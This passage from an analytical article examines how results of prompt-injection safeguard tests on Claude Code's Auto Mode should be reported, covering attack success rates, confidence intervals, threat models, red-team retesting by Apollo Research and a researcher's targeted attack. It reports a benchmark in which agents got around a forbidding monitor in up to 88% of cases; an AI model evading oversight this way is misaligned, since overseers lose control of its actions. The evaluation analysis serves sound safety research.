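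Rehberger's figure needs similar care. Three successes in five runs gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%. If the three variants are equally effective, the interval for all fifteen runs is about 38% to 88%. He described the results as representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive". The results show that a fairly reliable attack existed, but not how often Claude Code users will encounter one.

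### Before and after safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI argues that developers should report what a model can do before they add safeguards as well as how well the safeguards hold under attack. Its example uses older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the knowledge test, so an attacker would probably gain less by jailbreaking it than by jailbreaking o1. Neither score alone would reveal both differences. (FAR.AI had no access to the models without their safeguards, so it measured knowledge with questions mild enough for the public versions to answer.)

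Attack success rates also need a comparison with the safeguard turned off. Anthropic reports one for Auto Mode:

| System | ASR without automatic review | ASR with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

At 720 runs per model, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 runs, so Auto Mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Even if it made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks, but very weak evidence that Auto Mode helps. The same attacks succeeded 137 times against GPT-5.6 Sol without review, so they weren't feeble. For Codex, the test shows a clear benefit from automatic review, which reduced successful attacks by about 70%.

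Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 is better evidence for Auto Mode. The Decoder reports that 11 scenarios were broken without safeguards, and that the number fell to zero only with Auto Mode on.

In a separate study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. This strongly supports Anthropic's claim that Auto Mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. But the classifier missed 11% of them, and a reader who saw only the 0.00% might think it missed nothing.

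### What to report

Under the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for safeguard evaluation, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans further assessment after release, and explains why all of this is sufficient. This order stops a developer from running a convenient test and then deciding what it proved.

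The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a result, with the details Anthropic's announcement gives for the Trajectory Labs test.

| Item | In the Auto Mode test | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude in Auto Mode resists indirect prompt injection | Readers extend the result to other dangers, such as accidental deletions |
| Threat model | Attackers who prepare on an older model | Readers assume it covers attackers who prepare on the current one |
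| Access | No feedback from the tested models | Strong and weak attackers look the same |
| Budget | Ten runs per scenario, with no figure for the work of writing the attacks | A brief search looks as thorough as a long one |
| Stopping rule | Ten runs of every scenario | A team can restart its count after each fix and always report zero |
| ASR by budget | Share of runs only | Readers can't tell how much retrying helps |
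| Results by harm type | Text and browser tasks separately, but not fraud, phishing and data theft | Good results on many mild harms can hide a bad result on a severe one |
| Judge error | Not stated | Successes that the judge missed look like resistance |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | Zero in ten runs looks as good as zero in ten thousand |
| False refusals | Not stated for these scenarios | An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score |
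| Configuration | Claude Code 2.1.205, high reasoning effort, Trajectory Labs' own browser tools | Readers apply the result to products with different tools or settings |
| Date | Versions available on 17 July 2026 | Readers apply the result to later versions |

Anthropic disclosed a lot of this, including several details that weaken its own headline, but "0.00%" is much easier to repeat than the conditions.

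A safety claim is more useful if it describes an outcome, such as how often outside material leads the agent to run an attacker's code, and then lists the techniques tested. A claim about prompt injection depends on how the term is defined. Crosley reports that Willison later agreed with a reader who said Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never read an attacker's instructions and followed them. By that definition, the attack doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about prompt injection, but it still leaves the user's computer running an attacker's code.

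Splitting results by type of harm increases the uncertainty. If 24 of the 72 scenarios involved financial fraud, zero successes in those would leave an upper limit of about 12% for fraud, counting each scenario once. A developer who is worried about one harm therefore needs many scenarios for that harm, and can't rely on results from the others.

When a judge reports no successes, the count contains no false alarms, but the judge may have missed real successes. If it misses a share m of them, the upper limit for n independent runs becomes about 3 / (n × (1 − m)). For 720 runs, missing a quarter of the successes would raise the limit from about 0.42% to 0.56%. The formula assumes that the judge misses successes at random. If it overlooks one kind of harm entirely, the test gives no limit for that harm.

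Needless refusals are hard to count for an agent because someone has to decide whether each block was justified. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish that because it counts correct and mistaken blocks together. Mistaken blocks can also make an attack worse. According to Crosley, Claude noticed the intrusion in a few of Rehberger's runs and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of prompt injection for coding agents, pairs each attack with a legitimate bug to fix and scores whether the agent fixes the bug, resists the attack, and detects it.

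Users can also change the configuration, which creates a risk that a test with default settings wouldn't measure. In Auto Mode, a user's own permission rules apply before the classifier, except for rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Most of those rules are probably broad enough for Auto Mode to set aside, but a narrower rule can let an action through without the classifier checking it.

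### When a result expires

Developers often fix the weaknesses a test finds, so by publication the result may describe a system that no one uses. The solution is to test again with attacks the developer hasn't seen. Anthropic did this with a classifier that detects attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept private. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and private attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

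This is good evidence that the fix worked on more than the attacks Apollo had shared. The new misses also show why a developer can't keep the old result and just add that it has since fixed the failures. Anthropic warns that the 7% comes from attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses and isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

Claude Code has changed since both the Trajectory Labs test and Rehberger's attack. Crosley reports that in the first two days of September, version 2.1.257 reduced what Auto Mode approves by itself and version 2.1.259 added a stricter setting for agents that run unattended. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The 0% and the 60% to 80% were measured on older versions, so someone would have to repeat both tests to get figures for the newer ones. The comparison with Codex was already out of date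 when Anthropic published it, because OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before.

A result may not apply to a new product either. In October, Anthropic said that Auto Mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that its published data was specific to Claude Code. An app with access to someone's email or calendar gives an attacker different opportunities, so it needs its own test.

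Better attacks can make a result obsolete even if the system stays the same. A developer who tested a model with a generic search program in early 2026 doesn't know how it would perform against an attacker like GPT-Red. Publishing an attack, as Rehberger did, can also make earlier results obsolete. New tests can also reveal dangers that the old ones left out. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark in which agents doing ordinary work came across operations that a monitor forbade. With three attempts, the agents got around the monitor in up to 88% of cases, although no attacker had asked them to.

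Planning for assessment after release, as the UK institute recommends, is therefore as important as the original test. A developer could state in advance what will trigger a new test, such as a new model, a change to the classifier or the agent's tools, or a credible public attack. It could also set a date after which it will stop quoting the result.

### Rewriting the 0.00%

A version of Anthropic's claim that the evidence supports would be:

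Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205 with Auto Mode on, using prompt-injection attacks developed on an older model. None of the 720 attempts (72 scenarios, ten runs each) succeeded. For attacks of this kind, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all runs are independent and about 4% if only the scenarios are independent. The test did not cover attacks tailored to Opus 5 in Auto Mode. In August 2026, an outside researcher's targeted attack on that combination succeeded in 10 of 15 runs.

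This is longer than "0.00%", but it would still fit in a caption under the chart.

A result about a mild but frequent harm needs to be stated differently. Suppose a coding agent sometimes discards a user's unsaved work by mistake. There is no attacker, so the attack budget and stopping rule don't matter. The developer instead needs to take a random sample of ordinary sessions and count those in which the harm occurs. Needless blocks also matter more, because blocking thousands of legitimate actions could waste more of users' time than the lost work does.

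Anthropic's data on real sessions can't supply this rate. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of Auto Mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones, but only among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Those percentages may be far higher than the rates across all sessions. With a random sample, the developer could write something like this (the numbers are invented):

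> In 60 of 20,000 randomly chosen sessions in October 2026, or 0.3% (95% interval 0.23% to 0.39%), the agent discarded unsaved work without being asked. That is about 3,000 cases per million sessions. In the same sample, it needlessly blocked a legitimate action in 400 sessions, or 2%.
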